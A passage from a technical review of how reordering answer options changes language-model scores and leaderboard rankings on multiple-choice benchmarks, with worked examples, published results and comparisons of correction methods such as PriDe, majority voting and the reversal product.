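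Two smaller question sets gave similar results for Jev. On 300 MMLU-Pro questions, both versions averaged about 86%. They lost 8.7% and 10.2% of their initially correct answers when the options were reordered, compared with 1.1% and 2.7% when the questions were repeated. On GPQA Diamond, they lost 16.4% and 22.1% after reordering, compared with 4.1% and 7.1% after repetition. The language models' losses from reordering on GPQA Diamond ranged from 3.3% for GPT-6.1-sol to 44.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

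The design limits comparisons with other studies because each option kept its letter when it moved. A preference for a particular letter could not by itself change an answer, so the results mostly reflect sensitivity to position. A test that left the letters in place and moved only the option text might find larger effects.

### Reasoning models on the LSAT

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that order has stopped mattering. Ku gave 1,037 LSAT questions to eight models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, once with the options in the published order and once in a single shuffled version. Six are large or strong models, and two are small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

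The table gives Ku's results in percent. "Errors not repeated", calculated from Ku's counts, is the share of a model's errors across both runs that occurred in only one of them. The last column comes from a separate test without reordering, in which each model answered every question five times.

| Model | Published order | Shuffled | Right in only one run | Errors not repeated | Same answer five times |
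|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 0.5 | 20 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 98.5 | 0.7 | 23 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 1.1 | 26 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 49 | 94.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.0 | 3.1 | 53 | 92.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.2 | 6.2 | 46 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.1 | 25.0 | 34 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 35 | 35.3 |

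Every model's accuracy changed by less than one point. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, statistical tests confirmed that any change was smaller than 2 points, overall and in each section of the exam. The six stronger models switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, compared with 25% to 30% for the two small ones. These figures leave out switches between two wrong options, so the total share of changed answers is somewhat higher, especially for the small models.

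The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which Ku attributes to random variation rather than a reaction to position. Equal gains and losses alone don't establish that, because a random shuffle would also help a model that prefers certain letters about as often as it hurt it. Better evidence for Ku's reading is that no model chose some letters significantly more often than others, and that even when the order stayed the same, the small models gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half of the questions.

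### Robustness or a ceiling effect

If a model gets 99% of the questions right, what it does when it is unsure can hardly change its score. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, argues that steady scores at this level are therefore no evidence of robustness.

Tamba tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, with the answer options for each question in every possible order. A statistical test detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Accuracy fell steadily in the weaker models as the correct option moved from A to D, while in others it dropped mainly at D. Frontier models score above 95% on standard MMLU, so Tamba concludes that a failure to detect bias there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

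The size of the experiment helps explain the upper limit. The 24,000 calls work out to 50 questions per subject for each model, or 1,200 answers across the 24 orderings. At 98% accuracy, only 24 answers would be wrong, about six for each letter the correct option can have. Even a fairly strong preference for one letter would be hard to detect from so few errors.

Ku's counts support part of the objection. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B made about half of their errors in only one of the two runs, a larger share than the small models did. Their answers look steady mainly because they make few errors. The comparison makes the small models look slightly steadier than they are, because a model that is often wrong will repeat more of its errors by chance. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still appear steadier, but the evidence for each is only 5 to 11 questions.

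Hanna and Feng found lower flip rates on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU, which also fits the objection, since the models were the same and the ARC-Challenge questions were easier.

However, the limits of 60% and 95% do not hold in general. In the placement test by Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama 2 7B averaged only 39% on MMLU, yet its accuracy varied by 43 points between answer letters. GPT-3.5 scored 17% and 30% on logic games, which is also a clear difference. At the upper end, a test with more questions can detect a preference that Tamba would have missed.

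A ceiling alone can't easily explain the results, because it implies that strong models would become sensitive to order again on harder questions. The six language models tested on Song and colleagues' main collection scored only 56% to 72%, so their scores had plenty of room to move. Their answers did become less stable on the 400 hardest SuperGPQA questions, where five of the six lost between 14% and 36% of their initially correct answers over the eight presentations. But in the collection as a whole, most of the changes also occurred when the order stayed the same, and reordering added only a few points.

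*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined models that check answers to questions about videos. Across ten setups, lower accuracy went with a stronger drift toward option A (rank correlation −0.95). However, this correlation depended on one weak model, Phi-3.5-Vision, and the others showed no clear trend. The paper describes this as a threshold of ability above which the drift is absent. With a ceiling effect, the drift would more likely decline gradually as accuracy rises, although a gradual decline would be easy to miss with so few setups.

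High accuracy therefore explains much of why scores on easy tests stay steady when the options are reordered, but the best recent models also seem less sensitive to order than those of 2023. The evidence for this comes mostly from models that reason before answering. When DeepSeek-V4 answered without reasoning first, its MMLU accuracy still varied by 8.1 points depending on which letter the correct answer had.

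### Tests without a right answer

Some tests use listed options to measure a model's tendencies instead of its knowledge, such as which of two stories it prefers or what it would do in an invented crisis. The result is how often the model chooses each kind of option, not an accuracy score, so the order of the options can change it directly.

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, each with a cautious option and a forceful one. Regardless of order, the model chooses caution in 30 of them and force in another 30. In the remaining 40, it picks whichever option comes first. The model appears to choose caution 70% of the time if the cautious option is always first, but 30% if the forceful option is.

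If a test always lists the same kind of option first, the effects of a model's position preference don't cancel out, just as they wouldn't on a benchmark with every correct option at A. High ability protects against this bias less than it does on a knowledge test, because the questions may have no correct answer.

Recent models can be very sensitive to order on such tests. In April 2026, @LechMazur (2026) published a benchmark in which models judge two lightly edited versions of the same story, then judge them again with the order swapped. The median model reversed its preference in 45% of the pairs on which it made a clear choice. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%.

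A judge that chose at random would reverse its preference in about half of the pairs, and one that always chose the story shown first would reverse it in all of them. The median of 45% could therefore reflect near-random choices between versions that hardly differ. GPT-5.4's rate of 66% is harder to explain that way and suggests that it often chose by position rather than by content.

The effect depends on how close the decision is. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) tested models on choices between two answers, shown in both orders, using datasets with different levels of uncertainty. Two of the datasets involved subjective judgments. One had pairs of answers that people had rated, and the other had pairs of replies from a Reddit debating forum in which only one reply had earned credit for being persuasive. Order had a negligible effect when uncertainty was low, but the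 effect grew steeply as uncertainty rose and was especially strong for subjective judgments. The formula of a content score plus a bonus would predict this for close decisions.

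## Why a single ordering can put the wrong model ahead

Most leaderboards run each model on a benchmark once, with the answer options in the published order, and rank the models by score. This can put the worse of two models ahead, where the worse model is the one with lower accuracy averaged over all orderings. The published order may happen to suit that model on more questions, or it may favor that model in every run.

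### Reversals by chance

Let σX and σY be the order SDs of models X and Y, and let ρ be the correlation between their accuracies across orderings. The difference between the two scores then varies across orderings with

variance of (X − Y) = σX² + σY² − 2ρσXσY

On the earlier benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model with a fifth of its answers unstable had an order SD of 0.7 points. Suppose models X and Y both have that SD, their scores vary independently, and X is truly 1 point better. The difference between their scores has a variance of 0.49 + 0.49, so its SD is 0.99 points. If the difference is normally distributed, Y scores higher than X in about 16% of runs. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the SD of the difference drops to 0.7 points and the chance of a reversal drops to 8%.

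| Correlation | SD of the difference | True lead of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 1.14 | 33% | 19% | 4% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |

The correlation is zero if the evaluator shuffles the options separately for each model. If both models get the same shuffle, the correlation depends on whether they do well on the same orderings. In the planet question, suppose X favors A, so it wrongly picks Saturn in the six orderings with Saturn at A. If Y also favors A, both models are wrong in the same orderings, and the correlation on this question is 1. If Y favors D instead, it wrongly picks Saturn in the six orderings with Saturn at D. Both models are then right in 12 of the 24 orderings, or 50%, whereas independent errors would give 56%. The correlation is −0.33, and the difference between the models' scores varies more than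 it would with separate shuffles.

A single ordering is much more likely to put the wrong model ahead on a small benchmark than on a large one. With the same share of unstable questions and no correlation, a true lead of 1 point would reverse in about a third of runs on the small GPQA Diamond, but in only about one run in 10,000 on MMLU.

A single ordering can also put one of two equally accurate models ahead by chance. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across orderings and the two scores vary independently, the models will finish 0.8 points apart on average.

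Chance is more likely to reverse at least one pair of models on a long leaderboard. With 11 models of this kind, each truly 1 point ahead of the next, a single run would reverse 1.6 of the ten neighboring pairs on average. In a real example where the judges varied rather than the option order, *Whose Gold?* (2026) ranked six models by how often people preferred their answers, once with crowd workers as judges and once with experts. The resulting shifts in the models' win rates had an SD of 1.9 points, and the difference between two models' shifts had an SD of 2.6 points.

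The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but when the researchers resampled the items, at least one model changed place in 28% of the resamples. A calculation using only the measured shifts gave almost exactly the same figure. Models next to each other in the ranking were 4.0 points apart on average. With gaps of 2.2 points, as on a longer leaderboard, the estimated chance that at least one model would change place rose to 86%.

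### An answer key can reward a letter preference

Some advantages recur every time an evaluator uses the published order. If a benchmark has more correct answers at D than at A, a model that favors D gains points and a model that favors A loses them. In this invented example, the models are mirror images of each other:

| | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct options at the letter | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% | |
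| Accuracy of model X there | 70% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Accuracy of model Y there | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 79% |

Model X scores 0.20 × 70 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.30 × 90, or 81%. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four positions, both models would score 80%. X's 2-point lead therefore comes entirely from the answer key, and swapping the shares at A and D would give Y the same lead. Adding more questions with the same shares wouldn't shrink the lead, and repeating the run wouldn't show that the key caused it.

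More generally, if a model's accuracy at each letter doesn't depend on which questions have their correct option there, then

gain from the key = sum over letters of (share of correct options − 1/K) × accuracy at that letter

This gain can't exceed K × the SD of the letter shares × RStd. In the example, the shares have an SD of 3.5 points and each model has an RStd of 7.1 points, so the limit is 4 × 0.035 × 7.1, or about 1 point. X gains the full amount and Y loses it, because each model's accuracy on a letter rises or falls linearly with that letter's share of the key.

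The limit is small for models with weak letter preferences. AgentVQA's key has an SD of about 2.5 points. With that key, GPT-4.1 mini, whose RStd Hanna and Feng measured at 2.0 on MMLU, could gain or lose at most 0.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B, with an RStd of 5.6 when answering directly, could gain or lose up to 0.6. An uneven key can therefore change which of two such models ranks higher when their scores are close, but it can't account for a lead of several points.

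### Features of a published order that shuffling removes

People who write questions rarely list the options at random, so a random shuffle doesn't represent a published order well. Gupta and colleagues note that guides to writing tests recommend the logical order found in over 95% of MMLU questions, because a random order can make a question needlessly difficult for weaker students. If logical order also helps some language models more than others, it affects their ranking. Whether that makes the ranking wrong depends on its purpose. A user who will always give a model logically ordered options may care about its accuracy with them, but that accuracy doesn't show how well the model would do with another order.

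Options such as "all of the above" also tend to appear in a fixed position. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 78 questions had such an option. It was the correct answer to 41 of them, and in 37 of those it was option D. If each of the 78 questions has only one such option, a model that always picked it would get 41 right, compared with about 20 by guessing, which would add 1.9 points to its score on the whole sample. A model that favors D when unsure would gain many of the same points in the published order.

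A model may also have seen the benchmark during training. If it has memorized that the answer to a question is B, it is more likely to answer correctly in the published order and less likely to when the correct option moves to another letter. Alzahrani and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found signs of MMLU in the training data of several models. A model that has memorized the text of the correct option would still benefit after the options are reordered, so a leaked benchmark can also inflate a score in every ordering.

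Researchers have used reordering to look for such leaks. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a procedure for one question at a time:

1. Write the question followed by its options, in each of the 24 possible orderings.
2. For each ordering, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the options' tokens, each given the text before it.
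3. Mark the question as leaked if the published order has the highest total.

If the model had never seen the question and assigned about the same probability to all 24 orderings, the published order would be the most probable about 4% of the time. But the probabilities often differ even when the model hasn't seen the question. For example, it may assign a higher probability to "10, 20, 30, 40" than to "30, 10, 40, 20". Since the options of nearly all MMLU questions are in a logical order, this test could mark many questions as leaked when they aren't.

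Comparing models helps with this problem. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) applied a similar test to a question from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Qwen2-7B assigned the published order a higher probability than any of the other 23 orderings, while Llama 2 7B did not. That fits with a leak into Qwen's training data, though Qwen might also be better at Chinese and at recognizing a natural order. A variant of the method checks for any single ordering that is far more probable than the rest, in case the training data contained a shuffled copy. In one example it identified the 19th ordering on the list, a result that a natural order is less likely to explain.

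Published scores tend to be higher than scores from other orderings. In the experiment that moved all correct options to one letter at a time, ten of the 11 models scored higher in MMLU's published order than on average over the four letters. The average advantage across all 11 was 0.8 points, ranging from a gain of 2.7 for Llama 2 7B to a loss of 1.1 for Yi-6B. The advantage could come partly from logical order, the answer key, memorized answers, and the damage that reordering does to questions with "all of the above".

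The effect was larger in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark on which several options can be correct and the model must select all of them. All three models tested did worse after one random shuffle of each question's options, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate of selecting exactly the right set fell by 24 points. If the published order were no better than a random one, a shuffle should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. The researchers suggest that models learn positional habits from training data with fixed answer orders. The losses were unequal, which means the published order helped some of these models much more than others.

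### Rankings of 11 models under other orderings

To measure how much a ranking changes, Alzahrani and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a statistic that compares every possible pair of models in two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, a τ of 0 means half the pairs have changed order, and a τ of −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Eleven models form 55 pairs. If 15 of those pairs change order, τ is (40 − 15)/55, or 0.455.

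Recalculating from the published accuracies shows that the paper reports plain τ, although its text describes a rescaled version, (τ + 1)/2, which would be 0.727 in this case. A reader who took 0.455 for the rescaled version would conclude that 30 pairs had changed order, twice the actual number.

The table compares each reordering with the published order. The first four rows cover all of MMLU, and the last covers the three hand-checked subjects.

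| Reordering | Pairs reversed | τ | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct option at A | 15 of 55 | 0.455 | Llama 2 7B, 11th to 1st |
| Every correct option at B | 13 of 55 | 0.527 | Llama 2 7B Chat, 10th to 2nd |
| Every correct option at C | 13 of 55 | 0.527 | Llama 2 13B Chat, 8th to 3rd |
| Every correct option at D | 4 of 55 | 0.855 | Two models, by two places |
| Options shuffled, three subjects | 12 of 55 | 0.564 | Yi-6B, 3rd to 9th |

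Llama 2 7B came last in the published order with 41.8%, 31.6 points behind Yi-34B. When every correct option was at A, it scored 66.4%, just ahead of Yi-34B at 66.2%. It rose ten places, more than the maximum of eight that the paper gives.

The rankings are even less stable from one placement to another. Of the 55 pairs of models, 37 (67%) reversed at least once across the four letters. The 18 pairs that kept their order were all at least 5.9 points apart in the published order. Yi-34B ranked above nine of the other ten models in every placement, and lost to the tenth, Llama 2 7B, only at A.

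These reversals show how strongly letter preferences can affect a comparison, but the risk is smaller on an ordinary benchmark. Averaging each model's accuracy over the four placements gives the same ranking as the published order except for one pair. Llama 2 70B Chat led Mistral 7B by 1.6 points in the published order, but Mistral led by 0.2 points on average. That lead is too small to establish that Mistral was the better model, but the published order suggested a clearer difference between the two models than the average does.

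The shuffle of three subjects is closer to what might happen on an ordinary benchmark, although those subjects have only about 300 questions in total. Yi-6B's score fell from 41.3% to 33.0%. With so few questions, independent shuffling can produce an order SD of up to 2.9 points, and the difference between two runs can have an SD of up to 4.1. A change of 8.3 points would be unusual for a model chosen in advance, but it is less surprising as the largest change among 11 models. The scores were also close together, with only 7 points between third place and ninth after the shuffle.

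Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that Yi-6B may have overfitted to the style of the benchmark, partly because it also fell several places when they changed the answer symbols or the scoring method. They couldn't check this without Yi-6B's training data. The model's results on the full MMLU don't support the idea that it had memorized the order of the options. It was the only model that scored lower in the published order (61.1%) than on average over the four placements (62.2%).

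Gupta and colleagues found that rankings changed much less on their stricter measure, which requires a correct answer both before and after the options are shuffled. Only one of the 45 pairs among their ten models changed order. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct led the base version of Mixtral by 0.2 points with the options in their published order and trailed it by 0.2 on the stricter measure. Some larger leads did shrink, such as Llama 2 70B's lead over Llama 3 8B Instruct, which fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

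### How often newer models change places

Ok and colleagues report the largest count of reversals. They compared up to 41 open models on ten benchmarks with four or ten answer options. They counted a pair of models as reversed on a benchmark if one model was ahead in some cyclic ordering of the options and the other was ahead in another, and found that 15.4% of the pairs reversed.

The figure is far below 67% partly because Ok and colleagues rotated the options in all the questions together. This keeps the correct options spread over the letters, so a letter preference has less effect on the total score. Consistent with this, when they corrected for each model's estimated letter preference, the average placement range fell from 16.7 points to 9.6, but the share of reversed pairs stayed at 15.4%. Most of these reversals therefore seem to come from answer changes that don't follow a single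 preference across all the questions.

The average of 15.4% probably understates the risk for close competitors, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and many pairs were too far apart to reverse. But each pair had at least four orderings in which to reverse, and ten on MMLU-Pro, so any one new run is less likely to reverse a given pair. The count used only the questions every model had answered in all the orderings. Counting each pair on all the questions its two models shared gave somewhat fewer reversals.

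The order of close competitors is also easy to reverse because the lead often depends on questions that one or both models answer inconsistently. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested models in 26 set-ups that varied the option order, the prompt format and the scoring method. Neighboring models were tied on the questions that both answered consistently. In the earlier formula for accuracy at a given letter, S + F × h, this would mean that the models differ little in S, the share of questions they always get right, and that the lead comes from the questions on which their answers change.

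That is a strict definition of stability, because a question drops out if a new prompt format or scoring method changes the result. The remaining questions are likely to be either easy or very hard for both models, which makes a tie more likely. Option order was also the least damaging of the three factors. When the study counted only answers that stayed correct as one factor varied, average accuracy was 60% for option order, 40% for prompt format and 31% for scoring method. Changing only the scoring method may therefore reverse the ranking of more pairs of models than changing only the option order.

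Rankings of strong reasoning models have been more stable. In Ku's LSAT test, all eight models finished in the same order before and after the shuffle, although GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.2 points, or about two questions. Each of these two models switched between right and wrong on five to seven questions, so another shuffle could easily have reversed their order, even though neither model's accuracy moved by more than about 0.1 points in this one.

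### A range wider than the lead

A model's score can vary across orderings by more than its lead without any of those orderings putting the other model ahead. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found two such cases in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*. They compared two systems that score several candidate responses to a prompt and choose the best one. One was a version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to be less sensitive to order. It reads several responses together, so their order can affect its scores. The other, Skywork, scores each response alone, so order doesn't affect its scores.

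The team ran the Qwen system in ten random orderings on each of five collections of prompts. On two of them, the range of its score exceeded the average gap between the systems:

| Collection | Average gap | Leader | Range over ten orderings | Order SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 3.1 points | Skywork | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |
| PPE MMLU-Pro | 1.9 points | Qwen system | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

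The score here is the quality of the top-ranked response, on a scale from 0 to 100. The leader stayed the same in all ten orderings on both collections.

The range runs from a system's lowest score to its highest, but the ranking reverses only if the score moves from its average past the other system's score. On Nectar, the range of 4.8 points is wider than the gap of 3.1, but if it were centered on the average, it would extend only 2.4 points in each direction, which is too little to reverse the ranking. Only one of the systems depends on order, so σY is zero and the SD of the difference is σX. If Skywork had been as sensitive to order as the Qwen system, and the two scores had varied independently, the SD would have been 41% larger.

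The result is still weak evidence that the leads would hold under other orderings. On PPE MMLU-Pro, the gap is about 1.5 SDs, so each new ordering has a 7% chance of reversing the lead, assuming a normal distribution. Ten orderings would produce no reversal about half the time. On Nectar, where the gap is 1.9 SDs, the chance per ordering is about 3%, and ten orderings would produce no reversal about three times out of four. An evaluator who kept drawing random orderings should expect to eventually find one that changes the leader on either collection.

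### When a ranking is safe

The flip rates of two models can guarantee that no cyclic ordering reverses them. Suppose X leads Y by L points in one cyclic ordering. In any other, X can lose at most its flip rate FX, and Y can gain at most its flip rate FY, because answers change only on those questions. X's lead is therefore always at least

L − FX − FY

If the lead L is larger than the sum of the two models' flip rates, it can't reverse. This holds even if the evaluator chooses a different rotation of the answer options for each question, as long as both flip rates cover all the rotations. An ordering that isn't one of these rotations could still reverse the models' ranking.

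Few real comparisons meet this condition. None of the six pairs among Hanna and Feng's four models meets it on either MMLU or ARC-Challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 led Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points on MMLU, but their flip rates add up to 77%. Even GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had flip rates of 3.6% and 11.6% on 535 MMLU questions, would need to be more than 15.2 points apart. Because the answers of models like these can change when the same prompt is repeated, the guarantee also covers only the recorded runs.

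An evaluator who has both models' answers to each question can run a more precise test by comparing X's worst accuracy (the share of questions it gets right in every tested ordering) with Y's best (the share it gets right in at least one). Suppose X is always right on 70% of questions and sometimes right on another 20%, while Y is always right on 52% and sometimes right on another 16%. Their average accuracies might be 80% and 60%, a 20-point lead that is smaller than their combined flip rates of at least 36%. But X never scores below 70% and Y never scores above 68%, so none of the tested orderings can put Y ahead.

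Most pairs will fail this test too, because it allows for the worst ordering for X and the best for Y on every question. With random shuffles, the chance of a reversal falls below 5% when the true lead exceeds 1.64 times the SD of the difference, and below 1% at 2.33 times. If a fifth of each model's answers are unstable, as in the earlier examples, and the models' scores vary independently, the 5% threshold is 0.4 points on MMLU, 1.6 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

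A single run can't establish the true lead, because the observed lead includes the luck of that ordering. The problem is worst at the top of a long leaderboard, where the first-place model is more likely than the others to have had a favorable ordering. A threshold based on random shuffles also doesn't account for advantages built into the published order, such as an uneven answer key or memorized answer letters, which only a run in another ordering can reveal.

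A model's lead can come from the choice of questions even if it holds in every ordering. On PPE MMLU-Pro, the Qwen system beat Skywork in all ten orderings, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead ran from −1.7 to 5.5 points after allowing for question-sampling error. Skywork could therefore have come out ahead on another set of similar prompts without any change in order.

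## Averaging over orderings and correcting for letter preference

To keep a score from depending on one ordering, an evaluator can run the benchmark with several orderings and average the scores. Other methods change the model's answers, either by combining its answers from several orderings or by estimating and removing its preference for certain letters.

The planet question can illustrate all of them. As before, Neptune has a content score of 2.0, Saturn 1.8, and Mars and Venus 0, and the option at A gets a bonus of 0.5. In the four cyclic orderings, these scores give the following probabilities:

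| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published order | Mars 10% | Neptune 46% | Venus 6% | Saturn 38% | Neptune |
| Rotated once | Neptune 60% | Venus 5% | Saturn 30% | Mars 5% | Neptune |
| Rotated twice | Venus 10% | Saturn 38% | Mars 6% | Neptune 46% | Neptune |
| Rotated three times | Saturn 52% | Mars 5% | Neptune 38% | Venus 5% | Saturn |

### Averaging the score or combining the answers

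The evaluator runs the whole benchmark in each ordering and averages the accuracies. The model gets this question right in three of the four orderings, so the question counts as 0.75 of a correct answer.

Combining the answers takes the same four calls per question but produces a single final answer. A majority vote picks the content the model chose most often. Neptune wins by three to one, so the question counts as fully correct. A two-two split needs a tie-breaking rule, such as picking the content with the higher average probability. The mean-probability method skips the vote and always picks the content with the highest average probability. Neptune averages 48% over the four orderings and Saturn 39%, so Neptune wins again. Each content appears once at every letter, which largely evens out the advantage of being at A.

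An averaged score measures how well the model does when someone asks it a question once, with the options in an arbitrary order. A combined score measures the model together with a voting procedure, and users get that performance only by making the extra calls. The choice of score can change a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly in every ordering and gets the rest wrong, while another is right in three of four orderings on 72% of questions and never right on the others. The first model leads 60% to 54% on averaged scores but trails 60% to 72% with a majority vote.

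Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. Their scores averaged over orderings were 49.4% and 67.4%. Averaging each option's probability across the four cyclic orderings before choosing an answer raised the scores to 54.8% and 71.2%. Majority vote gave similar accuracy.

A vote over a fixed set of orderings returns the same answer whichever of those orderings comes first, so its flip rate within the set is always zero. The answer can still depend on which orderings are in the set. Khan and colleagues compared the combined answer from the four cyclic orderings with the one from the four rotations of the reversed list, and the two differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Single orderings from the two sets differed on 42% and 28%.

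### Estimating a letter preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", to avoid running every question in every ordering. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small random sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each one in all the cyclic orderings.
2. For each sampled question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the orderings. Convert the averages back to probabilities that add up to one.
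3. Average these over the sampled questions to get the model's overall letter preference.
4. Run the remaining questions once. Divide each letter's probability by the model's preference for that letter and pick the option with the largest result.

For the sampled questions, the evaluator already has results for all the cyclic orderings and can average the probabilities across them. None of the steps uses the answer key.

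The second step works because each option's content appears once at every letter. The contents therefore add the same amount to each letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the letters. In the planet example, this step gives a preference of 35.5% for A and 21.5% for each of B, C and D.

Suppose the whole sample gives the same letter preference, and the model answers the planet question only once, with Saturn at A. Its raw probabilities are 51.5% for Saturn and 38.2% for Neptune. Dividing each by the preference for its letter gives about 1.5 for Saturn (51.5/35.5) and 1.8 for Neptune (38.2/21.5), so the corrected answer is Neptune. After rescaling, Neptune has 48% and Saturn 39%, the same probabilities the content scores would give without a bonus.

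PriDe works perfectly here because the example gives every question the same bonus. It helped less on 20 models from 2023, lowering RStd on ARC-Challenge by an average of 5.6 points and raising accuracy by an average of 1.3. Averaging each answer's probability over all the cyclic orderings lowered RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe also made some models less balanced. It raised Llama 2 70B's RStd on ARC-Challenge from 2.3 points to 5.2, perhaps because the errors in its estimate were larger than the small preference it was meant to remove.

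The gains in accuracy are net figures. For Llama 30B on MMLU, PriDe changed 3.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.0% from right to wrong. Combining the cyclic orderings changed 10.0% from wrong to right and 6.0% from right to wrong. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure about, while combining the orderings also changed some confident ones.

An estimate of letter preference from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend estimating it again when the type of question changes.

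Batch calibration is a simpler correction. In the version that Ok and colleagues tested, the evaluator averages each letter's probability over a sample of questions, then divides the letter's probability on each question by that average. The original method estimates its correction from the test questions, so it needs no extra model calls. However, if the options appear only in their published order, an uneven answer key can look like a letter preference, as it can in a count of chosen letters. Ok and colleagues avoided this by using every cyclic ordering of the options in each sampled question.

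### Multiplying the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) introduced the reversal product. The evaluator runs each question in one ordering and again with the list reversed, multiplies the two probabilities of each content, and picks the content with the largest product. Here is the planet question again, starting with Saturn at A:

| | Saturn | Mars | Neptune | Venus |
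|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in this ordering | 0.515 (at A) | 0.052 (at B) | 0.382 (at C) | 0.052 (at D) |
| Probability in the reverse | 0.376 (at D) | 0.062 (at C) | 0.459 (at B) | 0.102 (at A) |
| Product | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.175 | 0.005 |

The product picks Saturn, which is wrong, whereas PriDe picked the correct answer. The product also picks Saturn when we start from the published order, because Saturn is at A in the reversed order. The product is therefore wrong when we start from two of the four cyclic orderings, while the uncorrected model was wrong in only one.

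Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so each answer gets the bonuses of both letters it appears under. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so the answers at the ends of the list get the bonuses of A and D, and those in the middle get the bonuses of B and C. In this example, the bonuses of A and D add up to 0.5, and those of B and C add up to 0. Saturn's total is 1.8 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 4.1, just above Neptune's 4.0.

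A preference that falls by equal steps down the list cancels completely. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 for A to D, the bonuses for A and D add up to zero, as do those for B and C. The uncorrected model would still pick Saturn when Saturn is at A and Neptune at C, but Neptune would have the highest product whatever the starting order.

Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding known letter preferences to the scores that models had given on MMLU questions. Adding a preference for the first half of the list, or for alternate letters, did not change any answer from the reversal product. When they added a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, the product removed almost none of it. PriDe largely removed all three after estimating the preference again. On four-option benchmarks, the part of the models' own letter preferences that reversal does not cancel has about half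 the standard deviation of the whole, so the product should remove only some of the preference.

The gains in accuracy also vary by subject. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 14 points on elementary mathematics, but by no more than 2 on college mathematics.

### Cost in model calls

The table gives the number of calls for 1,000 four-option questions.

| Method | Calls | Uses letter probabilities |
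|---|---|---|
| One run in the published order | 1,000 | No |
| Average accuracy over the cyclic orderings | 4,000 | No |
| Majority vote over the cyclic orderings | 4,000 | No |
| Mean probability over the cyclic orderings | 4,000 | Yes |
| Reversal product | 2,000 | Yes |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1,150 | Yes |
| Batch calibration from the ordinary run | 1,000 | Yes |
| PriDe, then the reversal product | 2,100 | Yes |

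PriDe uses 200 calls for the 50 sampled questions and 950 for the rest, or 1,150 in total. With ten options, PriDe would take 1,450 calls and combining the cyclic orderings would take 10,000, while the reversal product would still take 2,000.

The low-compute methods lose much of their advantage when a model's probabilities aren't available. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to sample 100 answers to each prompt and use the share of answers at each letter in place of probabilities. Sampling that many answers from a model that writes out its reasoning would take far more compute than a majority vote over four orderings.

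### Effects on scores and rankings

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections and the reversal product on the same models and benchmarks they had used to count rank reversals. They used PriDe to correct for letter preference, estimated the preferences on 5% of the questions, and tested every method on the other 95%. The last two columns show changes in percentage points from the uncorrected results.

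| Method | Placement range | Pairs of models reversed | Accuracy | Same wrong answer in every ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 4.6 points | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

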